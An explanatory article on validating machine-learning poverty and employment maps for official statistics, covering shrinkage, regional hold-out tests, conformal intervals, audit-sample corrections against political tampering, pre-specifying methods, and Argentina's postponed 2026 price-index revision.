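Suppose *k* is 0.8 and *m* is 8 for a poverty map. The map would predict a rate of 64% for a district whose true rate is 70%, and the correction would restore it to (64 − 8) ÷ 0.8 = 70%. But dividing by 0.8 also enlarges random errors, so a prediction that was four points too high by chance becomes five points too high. The correction therefore works best for averages of many villages, where random errors largely cancel, and can make the estimate for a single village worse.

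The second method, Tweedie's correction, moves each prediction by an amount that depends on the distribution of predictions around it, instead of applying the same stretch everywhere. If far more predictions lie just below a village's value than just above it, the model has probably placed that village too low, closer to the more common values, so the method moves it up. The size of the shift also depends on how large the model's errors usually are. The paper's printed formula adds a term that would have to be subtracted to produce this outward shift, so an office should check the direction on its own held-out data.

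Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud tested Tweedie's correction on average wealth in districts. It raised the slope *k* from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points on the wealth index. In districts with at least 100 surveyed sites, the slope reached 0.99. Neither method corrects other kinds of bias, and both assume that the relationship found in the held-out sites also holds elsewhere. The researchers chose those sites at random, so many were probably close to sites used in training. The correction might work less well in a region that no interviewer has visited.

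They also tried a model trained to avoid large average errors in any fifth of the wealth distribution. It had almost no shrinkage, with a slope of 0.99, but its R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. An office that chose models by R² alone would have rejected it and used one that makes the poorest places look richer than they are.

### Errors in towns and in the countryside

Much of a model's R² can come from recognising which places are towns. Suppose a country has as many towns as villages, with poverty rates averaging around 20% in towns and 60% in villages, and a standard deviation of five points within each group. A model that predicts 20% for every town and 60% for every village has an R² of 0.94. But it can't help a rural aid programme choose between villages, because it predicts the same rate for all of them. Real models do better than this, but Merfeld and colleagues found that their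 geographic inputs seemed to act partly as proxies for population density and how urban a place is.

Algama and colleagues combined satellite data with the records of two phone operators to rank 13,985 small divisions of Sri Lanka from poorest to richest. They checked the ranking against a census-based asset index, separately for rural and urban divisions. The rank correlation was 0.76 among rural divisions but only 0.52 among urban ones.

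The definition of "poor" may explain part of the gap. The researchers trained the model to recognise divisions below a chosen value of the asset index, and all 1,925 of these were rural, so the model had no examples of urban poverty to learn from. City households may own more than villagers and still be unable to afford food and rent, so such a map could hide urban poverty. A city government might welcome this error, and an opposition party in the countryside would not object to it.

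Poor places with richer neighbours are also hard to estimate. Algama and colleagues compared each division with its eight nearest neighbours and found that the average error was about 11% larger among the third of divisions that differed most from them than among the third that differed least. Adding inputs that described how each division differed from its neighbours in the satellite data hardly helped.

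### Hold back whole regions

When analysts choose test villages at random, most of those villages have a neighbour in the training data, so the model may predict well by recognising the neighbourhood. The images can also overlap. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues used images about 6.7 kilometres across, so the images of two villages three kilometres apart show much of the same ground. To prevent this, they put nearby villages in the same group and kept a minimum distance of about 9.5 kilometres between groups.

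Testing on separated groups instead of randomly chosen sites probably lowers the score substantially. The networks that Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud tested on randomly chosen sites scored between 0.74 and 0.76. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues trained the same type of network on similar surveys but tested it on separated groups, and it scored 0.67. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey years and satellite inputs also differed.

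Algama and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in Sri Lanka, where they used a model to identify the poorest quarter of small divisions. It found 87% of them in a random test and 83% when the researchers held back whole administrative districts. Ranking the divisions by night-time darkness alone found 45%. The model's scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers could not rule out that the network processing the images had been trained on images of the held-back areas.

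They then held back one province at a time, trained the model on the other eight, and asked it to find the poorest quarter of divisions within the missing province:

| Province held back | Share of the poorest quarter found |
|---|---|
| Western | 94% |
| Southern | 81% |
| North Central | 59% |
| Uva | 58% |
| Northern | 46% |
| Any province, choosing at random | 25% |

The model did worst in the Northern Province, which was heavily affected by Sri Lanka's civil war. The study does not establish why, but the result shows the danger of using a model for a region that interviewers could not reach, since war and isolation may also change how poverty looks in overhead images. Figures for such regions are often the most politically sensitive.

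The right test depends on how the office will use the model. If the survey reached every district and the model only fills in the villages between survey sites, the office can hold back groups of nearby villages. If the survey missed whole districts or provinces, the office has to hold back areas of that size. In Merfeld and colleagues' simulations, the correlation for asset wealth was 0.92 in areas the survey had reached and 0.83 in areas it had missed.

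### Why change is harder to estimate than difference

A map can correctly show that one district is poorer than another but fail to show whether either has become poorer, because poverty usually differs more between places than it changes within a few years.

Suppose poverty rates vary between districts by a typical 20 points and a model's typical error is 10 points. Its R² is 1 − 10² ÷ 20² = 0.75, about as good as the best wealth maps. Five years later the office makes a second map with the same accuracy, after poverty rates have changed by a typical five points. If the errors in the two maps are unrelated, the error in the estimated change is:

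**√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points**

If the errors in the two maps were independent, the typical error in the estimated change would be almost three times the change the office wants to measure. In practice, many errors repeat. For example, an unusually bright mine will distort its village's estimate in both years. Repeated errors cancel when the office subtracts one map from the other, but even if the errors in the two maps have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error in the estimated change is about 4.5 points, nearly as large as the change being measured.

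Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Their estimates explained about two thirds of the differences in wealth between villages, but at most about half of the variation in how wealth had changed. They reached half only by averaging villages into districts, which removes much of the random error.

Satellite images are also slow to show hardship. After a drought or a jump in food prices, families may eat less while their roofs and roads stay the same. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud combined three years of images into one picture to remove clouds, and combining years would further blur a sudden downturn. Shrinkage also makes measured changes smaller.

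Averaging over the whole country removes most random errors but not errors that affect many villages at once, such as the false fall in poverty that an electrification programme can produce. Including more villages would only make the false fall look more certain.

A claim that poverty fell under a particular government should be based on comparable surveys from the beginning and end of the period. A model can help show where poverty fell most, if it has passed a test of how well it predicts change. For that test, the office trains the model on an earlier survey, predicts poverty at the time of a later one, and compares the predicted changes with the measured ones. Algama and colleagues had data only from 2012 and 2013, and warn that their results do not show how well the model would work in Sri Lanka today.

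### Employment

The evidence on employment is thinner than the evidence on wealth. The best-known study, *Tracking employment shocks using mobile phone data* by Toole and colleagues (2015), used call detail records from around a large European factory that had closed. A statistical test for sudden breaks in phone activity correctly identified the date of the layoffs and estimated their size. The researchers then looked for users whose calling behaviour changed in ways suggesting they had lost their jobs. These users had fewer social contacts and moved around less after the apparent job loss. Measuring the same changes across whole regions improved forecasts of the unemployment rate.

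The researchers still needed official unemployment figures to train and test the improved forecast, so it isn't an independent estimate. A factory closure is also unusually easy to detect. Job losses would be much harder to detect if thousands of shops each dismissed one assistant, and phone use can fall for other reasons, such as a price increase. The method also singles out people who have probably lost their jobs, so an office should receive only regional totals.

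More recent work uses satellite data. Merfeld and colleagues cite labour force participation, the share of people who are working or looking for work, among the outcomes for which such data are promising. Participation is easier to estimate than unemployment because it varies with lasting features of a place, such as how many people farm. A person normally counts as unemployed only if they are out of work, available for work and looking for it, and a satellite cannot distinguish someone who is looking from someone who has given up.

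Monthly employment figures must also be far more accurate than a map of regional differences. The US job revisions of 2025 showed that a tiny change in the total number of jobs can remove most of a month's reported growth. No satellite or phone model described here is nearly that precise. For now, such data are more useful for detecting large layoffs early, or for questioning an official figure that shows none, than for replacing a labour force survey.

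### How to make and check a prediction interval

A prediction interval shows the uncertainty in a single place's estimate. The coverage of these intervals is the share of places where the true value falls inside, which should be about 90% for 90% intervals. If the intervals are too narrow, users will trust the estimates more than they should. If an office reports no intervals, a politician can dismiss any unwelcome estimate as worthless while treating the welcome ones as exact.

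Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues make their intervals in two stages. They first train the model to predict percentiles as well as a central estimate. For the 95th percentile, the training penalises a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. This pushes the prediction up until only about 5% of true values should lie above it. The penalties are reversed for the 5th percentile, and the two percentiles form a raw 90% interval.

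The second stage, conformal prediction, widens or narrows the raw intervals according to how they perform on survey sites kept out of training. For each of these sites, the analysts calculate a score:

**score = the larger of (lower end − true value) and (true value − upper end)**

The score is negative if the true value lies inside the interval. Otherwise, it is the number of points by which the interval missed. Suppose an office has 19 such villages, and the raw intervals contain the true poverty rate in 15 of them. They miss in the other four by 1, 3, 6 and 11 points. For 90% coverage with 19 villages, the office takes the 18th score in ascending order, which is 6, and extends every interval by 6 points at both ends. For a new village, a raw interval of 44% to 60% becomes 38% to 66%.

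In the African data, the raw 90% intervals contained the true wealth of only 79.5% of neighbourhoods. After the correction, they contained 90.0%, but their median width was 28.7 points on the 100-point wealth index. An interval of that width around the average neighbourhood would include about 40% of the neighbourhoods in the data. Households at its lower end have basic floors and few durable possessions, while those at its upper end have televisions and refrigerators. The researchers argue that other models with a similar R² must have similar uncertainty, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

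The correct coverage depends on the assumption that the villages used for the correction are like those where the office will apply the model, as if someone had drawn both at random from the same group. An old survey or one that skipped a province doesn't meet this condition. The researchers say they have not established the coverage of their published map of Africa for 2021, because its grid squares differ from the past survey sites used for the correction.

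The 90% is also an average over all places. Intervals might contain the true value in 97% of towns but only 75% of remote villages and still pass the overall test. Merfeld and colleagues found a similar gap with another method, which randomly added the errors from surveyed places to the predictions 1,000 times to see how much the results varied. For asset wealth, their 95% intervals from XGBoost contained the census value in about 92% of surveyed areas but only 83% of unsurveyed ones. The traditional linear model's intervals did worse overall, averaging 78% coverage across both outcomes.

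### When the answer depends on a threshold

Governments often need to know only whether a place is below a poverty line. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues set a line at 20 points on the wealth index and classified each neighbourhood by its central estimate. The model wrongly placed 20% of the poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13% of the others below it.

Neighbourhoods whose intervals included the line then received a third label, "indeterminate". Adjusting the intervals separately for neighbourhoods above and below the line held both kinds of error to 5%. The evidence was still strong enough to classify 69% of the neighbourhoods. Ordinary conformal intervals were more cautious than necessary and classified only 34%.

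The third answer, "indeterminate", helps an office under pressure because an official who wants to remove a district from an aid list cannot present it as proof that the district is no longer poor. The office can send interviewers to the district instead. If too many small areas are indeterminate, it can also publish estimates for larger ones. As Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Poverty Mapping*, a map's useful level of detail is the scale at which its predictions remain accurate and meaningful, however fine the images.

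### Tests to pass before a figure becomes official

The office should set the pass marks before it sees the test results, and publish the results whether or not the model passes. If the model fails, its estimates might still be suitable as experimental statistics or for larger areas.

- **Independent truth.** Compare the estimates with a census or a large survey that the model has not seen, using the same definition of poverty or employment. Report the average error in percentage points and whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.
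- **The poorest places.** Report the slope *k* and the average error for the poorest fifth of areas, before and after any correction for shrinkage.
- **Town and countryside.** Calculate every score separately for each, because a good overall score may come mainly from telling them apart.
- **Missing regions.** Hold back areas as large as those the survey missed, and publish the worst result along with the average.
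- **Change.** If anyone will use the figures to show a trend, predict the change between two surveys without using the second, and compare the prediction with what the second survey found.
- **Coverage.** Check that 90% intervals contain about 90% of the true values overall, in the poorest areas and in places without survey data.
- **A simple rival.** Show that the model is more accurate than the last census or the survey's regional average, which are easier to explain and harder to adjust.

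## Correct the model with a protected random survey

A model that passes its tests can still put the national poverty rate several points too low, and someone can alter the model afterwards. A statistical office can measure the error with an audit sample, a random survey that the modellers never train on, and then remove it from the published figure.

### The difference estimator

The statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described this correction in 1976 as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it to machine learning under the name in their title, usually shortened to PPI. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that for an average the two formulas are identical:

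**corrected average = model's average for everyone + average of (measured − predicted) in the audit sample**

With N households in the country and n in the sample, this is:

**θ = (1/N) Σ ŷ + (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)**

The first sum covers every household and the second only the sampled ones. For a poverty rate, y is 1 if interviewers find that a household is poor and 0 otherwise. The prediction ŷ is the model's probability that the household is poor, which can be the predicted poverty rate of its village.

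The formula works because the true average equals the model's average plus the model's average error, however large that error is. The office can calculate the model's average exactly from all the predictions, and a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average error. "Unbiased" means that the estimates from all the samples the office could have drawn would average out to the true value. The estimate from any single sample can still be too high or too low, so the figure needs a margin of error.

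### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts that 30.0% of a country's households are poor. The office draws an audit sample of 2,000 households, for which the model predicts 30.5%. Interviewers find that 36.5% of them are poor. The model was therefore 6.0 points too low in the sample, and the corrected national figure is 30.0 + 6.0 = 36.0%.

The margin of error depends on how much the model's errors vary between households. If their standard deviation is 0.40, the 95% margin is:

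**1.96 × 0.40 ÷ √2,000 ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points**

The survey alone would give 36.5%, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points. It would need about 2,900 households to match the corrected figure's precision, so the model saves roughly 900 interviews but can't replace the other 2,000.

These margins assume the office picks households one by one from the whole country. To save on travel, it would more likely pick 100 villages and visit 20 households in each. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the twentieth interview in a village adds less information than the first. To account for this, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of households per village and ρ is the correlation between neighbours' errors. With 20 households per village and a correlation of about 0.05, the variance roughly doubles and the margin grows to 2.5 points.

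### What happens if someone lowers the predictions

Now suppose an official orders the modellers to lower every prediction by eight points before the draw:

| | Original model | Every prediction lowered by 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average for everyone | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Model's average in the audit sample | 30.5% | 22.5% |
| Survey result in the audit sample | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Correction | +6.0 | +14.0 |
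| Corrected figure | 36.0% | 36.0% |

The tampering lowers the first row and raises the correction by the same amount, so the corrected figure stays the same. The margin doesn't change either, because adding eight points to every error leaves their spread unchanged. If the office publishes the correction each year, a jump from 6 to 14 points will also prompt people to ask what happened to the model.

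Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, ran a similar test on a map of maize in the US state of Iowa. They treated the map as the truth, with maize at 35% of 100,000 points, and then randomly relabelled about 40% of the points with varying amounts of bias. The altered map with the lowest maize share showed only 21% maize, although 86% of its points were still correct. They then corrected the altered maps using samples of 100 true labels. Over 100 trials, the corrected estimates stayed centred on 35% at every level of bias.

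### Uneven tampering

An official could instead lower the predictions by 16 points in half the villages. If the choice of villages is unrelated to the model's existing errors, the national average again falls by eight points and the correction again restores it. But the errors now vary more, so the margin of error in the sample of 100 villages rises from 2.5 to about 2.9 points, because all 20 households in an affected village share the same false reduction. Lowering the predictions by 40 points in a fifth of the villages would raise the margin to about 4 points, which is worse than the roughly 3 points from the same clustered survey without a model.

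The official can't push the corrected figure in a chosen direction this way but can make it vaguer, and a vague figure is easier to dismiss. A later extension, PPI++, limits the damage by giving a bad model less weight:

**corrected average = survey result + λ × (model's average for everyone − model's average in the sample)**

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 the office ignores the model. The best value of λ is the covariance of the measured and predicted values divided by the variance of the predictions, so it falls towards zero as the predictions become less informative. Mozer points out that survey statisticians also knew this version already, as the generalised regression estimator. In the worked example, λ can move the result only between 36.0% and 36.5%, but the office should still calculate it by a fixed rule so that nobody can choose its value.

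Each province needs its own correction. Suppose a country has two equally large provinces, each with a true poverty rate of 36% and a predicted rate of 30%. An official then lowers the northern predictions by 16 points, to 14%. A single national correction adds 14 points to both provinces, which gives 28% in the north and 44% in the south. The national average is right, but each provincial estimate is off by eight points. Mozer derives the same result for treatment groups in an experiment and shows that a larger sample doesn't reduce the error. Calculating the correction separately in each province removes this error, but each province then has only half the sample, so the margin of error rises from 2.5 to about 3.5 points.

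### Keep the audit sample out of training

The correction fails if the model was trained on the audit sample. If it has memorised those households' answers, the correction is zero even if the model is badly wrong for other households.

Zhang, Tam and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at national statistical offices, note in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) that the difference estimator is exactly unbiased when the model was trained on data other than the survey sample. Lu and colleagues add that modellers must not use the sample to tune the model's settings either. The shrinkage correction that Pettersson and colleagues tested avoids the cost of a new survey but relies on old data.

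An office that can afford only one survey can split the sample. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly set part of the sample aside at random, train the model on the rest and record its errors on the part they set aside. The average of these errors becomes the correction. Cross-PPI, another extension of the method, also splits the sample. The margins of error then need more care, because *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) warns that the usual large-sample formulas can fail once machine-learning predictions enter a survey estimate.

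Splitting solves the statistical problem but gives the modellers access to the answers meant to check their work. An office that expects political pressure should pay for a separate audit sample if it can. It also needs a new sample each round, since modellers who have seen last year's answers can adjust the model to fit them. The modellers can use the old sample for training.

### Results from crops and forests

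Most of the recent applications concern land and farming. Lu and colleagues estimated deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon between 2000 and 2015 from a satellite map and 1,386 reference points. Adding the map made the estimate as precise as one from 1.8 times as many reference points alone, or about 2.4 times as many when they sampled separately from zones such as stable forest and regrowth. Angelopoulos and colleagues had earlier reported that their method reduced the number of labelled points needed for one finding about Amazon deforestation from 35 to 21, and for an analysis of Californian census data from 282 to 177.

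The correction can be large. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) mapped 7.87 million hectares of tree crops in the countries where the researchers had enough data to adjust the total. After they checked a random sample of locations against detailed satellite images, the estimate rose to 9.91 million hectares, with a margin of error of 2.08 million. The original total was about a fifth lower than the corrected estimate, though still just inside the margin of error.

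*Scalable Vision-Guided Crop Yield Estimation* (Li, Irgau and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 20,000 rice and maize fields in Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe where a crop insurer's staff had harvested and weighed sample plots. A neural network predicted each field's yield from photographs. Its predictions explained only 14–26% of the variation in yield within an insurance zone, so they would have been a poor substitute for weighing. Combining them with the weighed samples raised the effective sample size by up to 73% for rice and by 12–23% for maize, even in zones with as few as 20 measured fields. The researchers had no fields with photographs alone and simulated them by resampling the measured ones, so the gains in routine use could differ.

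None of these projects corrected an official poverty rate, but statisticians have proposed versions for official use. *Model Assisted Data Integration*, a paper on Statistics Denmark's website, describes an unbiased estimator that works with any model and is meant for routine production. *Audit sampling inference for official survey statistics*, a conference abstract, applies audit samples to predictions from machine learning and from administrative registers.

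### Where pressure goes next

The correction assumes that the survey answers are true. An official who can't change the figure through the model will therefore try to tamper with the survey, where changing a few answers can have a large effect.

The field team could replace 100 poor households in remote villages with 100 better-off ones near the road. The survey result would then fall from 36.5% to 31.5%. If the model gave the remote households a 50% chance of being poor and their replacements 20%, its average for the sample would fall by less, from 30.5% to 29.0%. The correction, which is the difference between the survey result and the model's average, would shrink from 6 points to 2.5, and the published figure would drop from 36.0% to 32.5%. Mozer recommends checking whether the predictions in the sample resemble those for the whole population. This check would expose a crude swap, but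 it would probably miss this one because the two average predictions would differ by only one point, which can easily happen by chance with 100 villages.

Changing the questionnaire is a less obvious way to lower measured poverty. People remember more purchases when an interviewer reads them a long list of foods rather than a short one. Switching to the longer list can therefore make households look less poor without any change in what they eat, and the office can truthfully call the switch an improvement. The office can measure the effect by giving the old questionnaire to a random half of the sample and the new one to the other half.

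Changing the poverty line is simpler still. Suppose 120 of the 730 poor households in the sample are just below the line. If the government lowers the line slightly, they no longer count as poor, and the survey result falls to 610 out of 2,000, or 30.5%. That equals the model's prediction for the sample, so the correction disappears and the official rate is 30.0%. The survey would even appear to confirm the model. The office should keep publishing the rate under the old line next to any new one.

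Modellers can also cheat if they learn which households are in the sample while they can still edit the predictions. They could lower the predictions by eight points for every household outside the sample. The model's national average would fall to 22.0%, but its average in the sample would stay at 30.5%, so the correction would stay at 6.0 points. The corrected figure would then be 28.0% instead of 36.0%. Even an honest team can cause a smaller error of this kind by updating the model between the national and sample predictions, so one frozen version must produce both.

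### How to protect the audit sample

The order of the work does much of the protecting:

1. The office fixes the poverty line, the questionnaire, the sample size and the formula for the correction.
2. The modelling team hands its predictions for the whole country to a custodian, such as a separate unit of the statistical office, and publishes a hash of the file.
3. The custodian draws the sample in public.
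4. Field staff who don't report to the modellers or to the ministry carry out the interviews.
5. The custodian stores the answers and keeps them from the modelling team and from ministers.
6. Once the interviews are complete, the custodian checks the predictions against the hash and calculates the corrected figure.

The public should be able to verify that the draw was random, but local officials shouldn't know in advance which villages the interviewers will visit, because they could hand out food there or coach the residents. To meet both requirements, the custodian can number every survey area and publish a hash of the numbered list. A published program then selects the areas, using the winning numbers of a lottery on a date announced beforehand as its starting value. Only someone who has the list can tell which villages the program has picked. After the fieldwork, the custodian releases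 the list of areas, without household addresses, so that anyone can rerun the program. Because the office has committed itself to one list and one lottery, it can't repeat the draw until it gets a convenient sample.

Interviewers will fail to reach some households, and each replacement is a chance to swap a poor household for a richer one. If the office draws a reserve list along with the original sample, the field team can't choose the replacements. The office should also publish how many households it replaced in each province and why. Return visits and location records help protect any survey, but they matter even more here because falsifying 100 interviews can move the national rate by several points.

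Sealing the results during fieldwork prevents a ministry from ending the survey early when the poverty rate looks good or extending it when the rate looks bad. Nobody should calculate an interim rate, and supervisors should see only what they need to check the interviewers' work.

### Cost and small areas

To halve the margin, the office has to interview four times as many households. With the spread and clustering in the worked example, a margin of one point takes about 12,300 interviews. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for calculating the sample size. An office can get a smaller margin from the same budget by sending more interviewers to places where the model's errors vary most. It will still need protected funding for the survey every time it updates the figure.

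Few countries could afford such a correction for every district. If 2,000 households are spread evenly over 200 districts, each has ten, and the margin of error for a single district is about 25 points even before accounting for clustering. The office can use data from other districts to make these estimates more stable, but *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) warns that such pooling can lower the overall error while making the margins for any single case unreliable.

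An official who cares about only one district can therefore lower its estimate with little risk that a national audit sample will reveal the change. The office could deter this by choosing five districts at random each year, after the modellers have submitted their predictions, and surveying 400 households in each. The margin of error in each district would be about 5.5 percentage points after allowing for clustering, which is small enough to expose a large distortion.

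### Non-response and places too dangerous to survey

Households don't all need the same chance of selection. An office that wants extra interviews in a remote province can give each household there less weight. In *Prediction-Powered Inference with Inverse Probability Weighting*, Datta and Polson (2025) weight the model's errors by the inverse of the chance of selection. Shirota (2026) notes in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* that the correction remains unbiased when these chances are known, even if neighbouring places have similar errors.

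Non-response is harder because nobody knows each household's chance of answering. If a tenth of the sample refuses or is never at home, and the model underestimates poverty by 26 points among these households but by 6 among the rest, the corrected figure will be two points too low. The margin of error won't reflect this, because it covers only the random choice of households. Shirota proves the related result that, for regression coefficients, a correction that doesn't fully correct for unequal selection can leave an error that the margin doesn't account for. The office can send its best interviewers back to a random sample of the missing households and use their answers to estimate how the rest differ from those that responded. It should also report the response rate for each province.

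A random draw can't select people who live in areas missing from the survey's list, such as a new slum or camp. The survey also misses people in places too dangerous to visit. Suppose a tenth of the population lives in a war zone where the model predicts 45% poverty, and the corrected rate for the rest of the country is 36.0%. Combining the two gives a national rate of 36.9%. If the true rate in the war zone is 70%, the national rate is 39.4%, and no interview in the accessible areas would reveal the error. The office should publish the corrected rate for the area it surveyed and list the war zone's modelled rate separately.

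A government could also keep interviewers out of an opposition stronghold by declaring it too dangerous. The custodian should therefore decide which areas to exclude before the draw, using security reports from more than one source, and publish the share of the population that lives in those areas.

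## Fix and record the method before seeing results

An audit sample protects the national figure in years when the office can afford one, but district estimates, and national figures between surveys, still depend mostly on the model. If the people who build the model can train many versions and look at each result, they can pick the one a minister would welcome and publish it without falsifying anything. To prevent this, the office has to decide how the model will work before anyone sees its results.

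### Five versions, five poverty rates

Suppose an office trains five versions of a poverty model and tests each on 100 villages held back from training. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Version | Building map | Type of model | Average error in test villages | National poverty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | Linear | 7.9 points | 32.4% |
| B | Old | Decision trees | 7.4 points | 31.6% |
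| C | New | Linear | 7.8 points | 30.9% |
| D | New | Decision trees | 7.5 points | 29.3% |
| E | Both, averaged | Decision trees | 7.6 points | 30.2% |

With only 100 test villages, chance could explain the small differences in error. A minister who has promised a rate below 30% will prefer version D, and the office could truthfully tell critics that version D has the second-lowest error.

The more versions the team trains, the further it can move the figure. If the results scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lowest one will typically be:

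**lowest result = average − c × 1.5**

*c* is about 1.16 for five versions, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100, so the lowest result is about 1.7, 2.8 and 3.8 points below the average, respectively. The usual uncertainty interval doesn't account for this gap, because the software calculates the interval as if the team had trained only the version it published.

The same thing can happen without bad intentions. Analysts who expect 30% and get 33% will search the code for mistakes and may well find one. If they get 29%, they may stop looking, although the code could contain just as many mistakes.

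### How to settle the method in advance

The office starts by writing a dated specification of the model's data, inputs, settings and rules for choosing between versions. The modellers use it to settle every choice that could change the estimate and to record what they will do if something goes wrong. For example, if the supplier hasn't delivered the new building map by 1 March, they will use last year's.

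A dated specification proves little if the modellers already had the data, because they could have tried 20 versions in private and then specified the one that gave the most convenient results. The office should deposit the specification with an outsider before the survey fieldwork ends. Alternatively, the custodian who guards the audit sample can withhold the new training data until the specification arrives.

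The rule for choosing the final version must leave no room for discretion. The office could choose the version with the lowest test error, but keep last year's method unless the new one beats it by at least 0.3 points. If version A is last year's method, this rule selects version B, which gives a poverty rate of 31.6%. Alternatively, the office could publish the average of all versions that pass validation, which here is 30.9%. Both rules are defensible, so the office has to commit to one before seeing the results.

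It also helps if the modellers work blind. Their software can show them the test errors but hide the national and district estimates until they have chosen a model. Particle physicists often do this so that they don't steer an analysis towards the result they expect.

The office then freezes the code, data and software versions, and publishes a hash of each file. It also has to fix the random seed, the starting value a program uses to generate the random numbers that many machine learning methods begin with. Different seeds can give slightly different estimates, so someone could rerun a frozen model with new seeds until a particular district no longer qualified for aid. The office can take the seed from a public lottery or average the estimates over, say, 50 seeds.

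People will still find mistakes after the freeze. The office should correct them whichever way they move the figure, and log who found each one, who approved the correction and what the estimates were before and after. Over the years, the log becomes evidence of whether corrections favour one direction. If each correction is equally likely to raise or lower the poverty estimate, the chance that ten in a row all lower it is about 1 in 1,000.

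When the office changes its method, it should run the old and new ones side by side for at least a year:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 34.0% | 33.5% |
| New method | 32.1% | 31.6% |

A government that compared 34.0% with 31.6% could announce a fall of 2.4 points. The fall is 0.5 points under either method, and the other 1.9 points come from the change of method. The office should publish all four figures and mark the break in every chart and data file, because people who download a single column of numbers won't read the method note.

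Fixing the method in advance doesn't guarantee a good model. A government could use last year's results to predict which method will give low figures, then press to have that method fixed in advance. The specification therefore needs outside review before it takes effect, and a date for the next review so that a bad method doesn't become permanent.

### Argentina's postponed price index

A government can also apply pressure by blocking a change of method, as Argentina's did in early 2026 with the consumer price index. The index involves no AI, but it depends on a similar choice. It averages price rises across goods and services, weighting each by its share of household spending. INDEC, the statistical office whose index an earlier government had manipulated from 2007 to 2015, still took these weights from a 2004–05 survey. *Argentina’s 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the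 severity, economists say* (Debre, 2026) mentions cigarettes, DVDs and landline phones as important items in the basket.

A newer survey, from 2017–18, gives more weight to services, many of which had become much more expensive as President Javier Milei's government cut subsidies. According to El Cronista, Milei's cabinet chief told Congress that INDEC had finished the technical work on a new index in March 2025. The IMF, which was lending to Argentina, expected the index to be released by the end of that year. INDEC eventually scheduled the release for 10 February 2026, with the inflation figure for January.

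Marco Lavagna, who had run INDEC since 2019, resigned on 2 February. *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits*, in the Buenos Aires Times, reports that he gave no reason. Within hours the economy minister, Luis Caputo, announced that INDEC would keep the old index. Caputo said Lavagna had wanted to switch immediately, while he and Milei wanted to wait until "the disinflation process" was complete.

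Caputo gave two reasons for waiting, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*. He said that if inflation fell under the new index, people might credit the new measurement instead of the government's policies, and that the change would make little difference. Lavagna had said much the same when he presented the new index, and had told El Cronista to expect differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

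Critics suspected that the government feared a higher inflation figure. MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026) reports that the budget assumed inflation of 10.1% for 2026, while private forecasters expected about twice as much. An economist told Debre that regulated prices would probably rise sharply that year and the new index would give them much more weight. A union representative at INDEC told the Herald that everything had been "up and running" for the switch and that the decision was political. The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) called the decision interference.

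Critics had accused Lavagna, too, of delaying the new index until after the 2025 midterm elections (Buenos Aires Times, 2026).

### Would the new index have shown higher inflation?

An outsider could check, because INDEC publishes price indexes for broad categories and the results of its spending surveys. Gonzalez-Rozada (2026), in *Inflación Actualizada*, combined INDEC's own prices with the spending shares of 2017–18:

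| Period | Official inflation | With the newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 117.8% | 125.5% |
| January 2026 | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| January to May 2026 | 14.7% | 15.1% |

By this estimate, the government would have got a slightly lower inflation figure in January if it had let the new index go ahead. The newer weights gave higher cumulative inflation only from March. The January estimate is somewhat uncertain because several categories change implausibly that month. Alcohol and tobacco rise by 34.6% and restaurants and hotels fall by 13.4%, probably because the old series joins the new one in January.

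The large gap for 2024 would not have entered the official record. Gonzalez-Rozada explains that statistical offices use a new basket only from its launch, join it to the old series, and leave past inflation as published. Caputo was therefore roughly right about the size of the difference, at least until May.

El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reports that the consultancy Qualy used the postponed method to calculate cumulative inflation of 344.3% since December 2023. This is 15.5 points above the official figure, but it puts prices only about 3.6% higher than the old index did (4.443 ÷ 4.288). *Inflación* (Núñez, 2026) gives annual inflation of 36.2% instead of the official 33.4%, but it uses a basket updated to 2026, which INDEC had not planned to use.

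Gonzalez-Rozada also warns that the choice of base year changes the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that households spent 40% of their money on services and 60% on goods at the time of the survey. Since then, service prices have risen tenfold and goods prices fivefold. This month services rise by 5% and goods by 2%. If the office applies the survey shares to today's prices, inflation is:

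**0.40 × 5 + 0.60 × 2 = 3.2%**

If it assumes instead that households still buy the same quantities as during the survey, services now take 4 ÷ (4 + 3) = 57% of spending, and inflation is:

**0.57 × 5 + 0.43 × 2 ≈ 3.7%**

Both calculations use the same survey and prices, so a specification that named only the survey would leave half a percentage point of monthly inflation open to negotiation.

### Why the postponement was political

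The decision was political even if the new index would have made little difference, because Caputo made the method depend on the result. Statisticians could replace the index's old weights only after inflation had fallen as far as the government wanted.

He reasonably worried about how people would interpret a fall in inflation, but INDEC could have addressed this with a parallel run. Publishing both indexes for a year would have shown how much of any fall came from the new weights.

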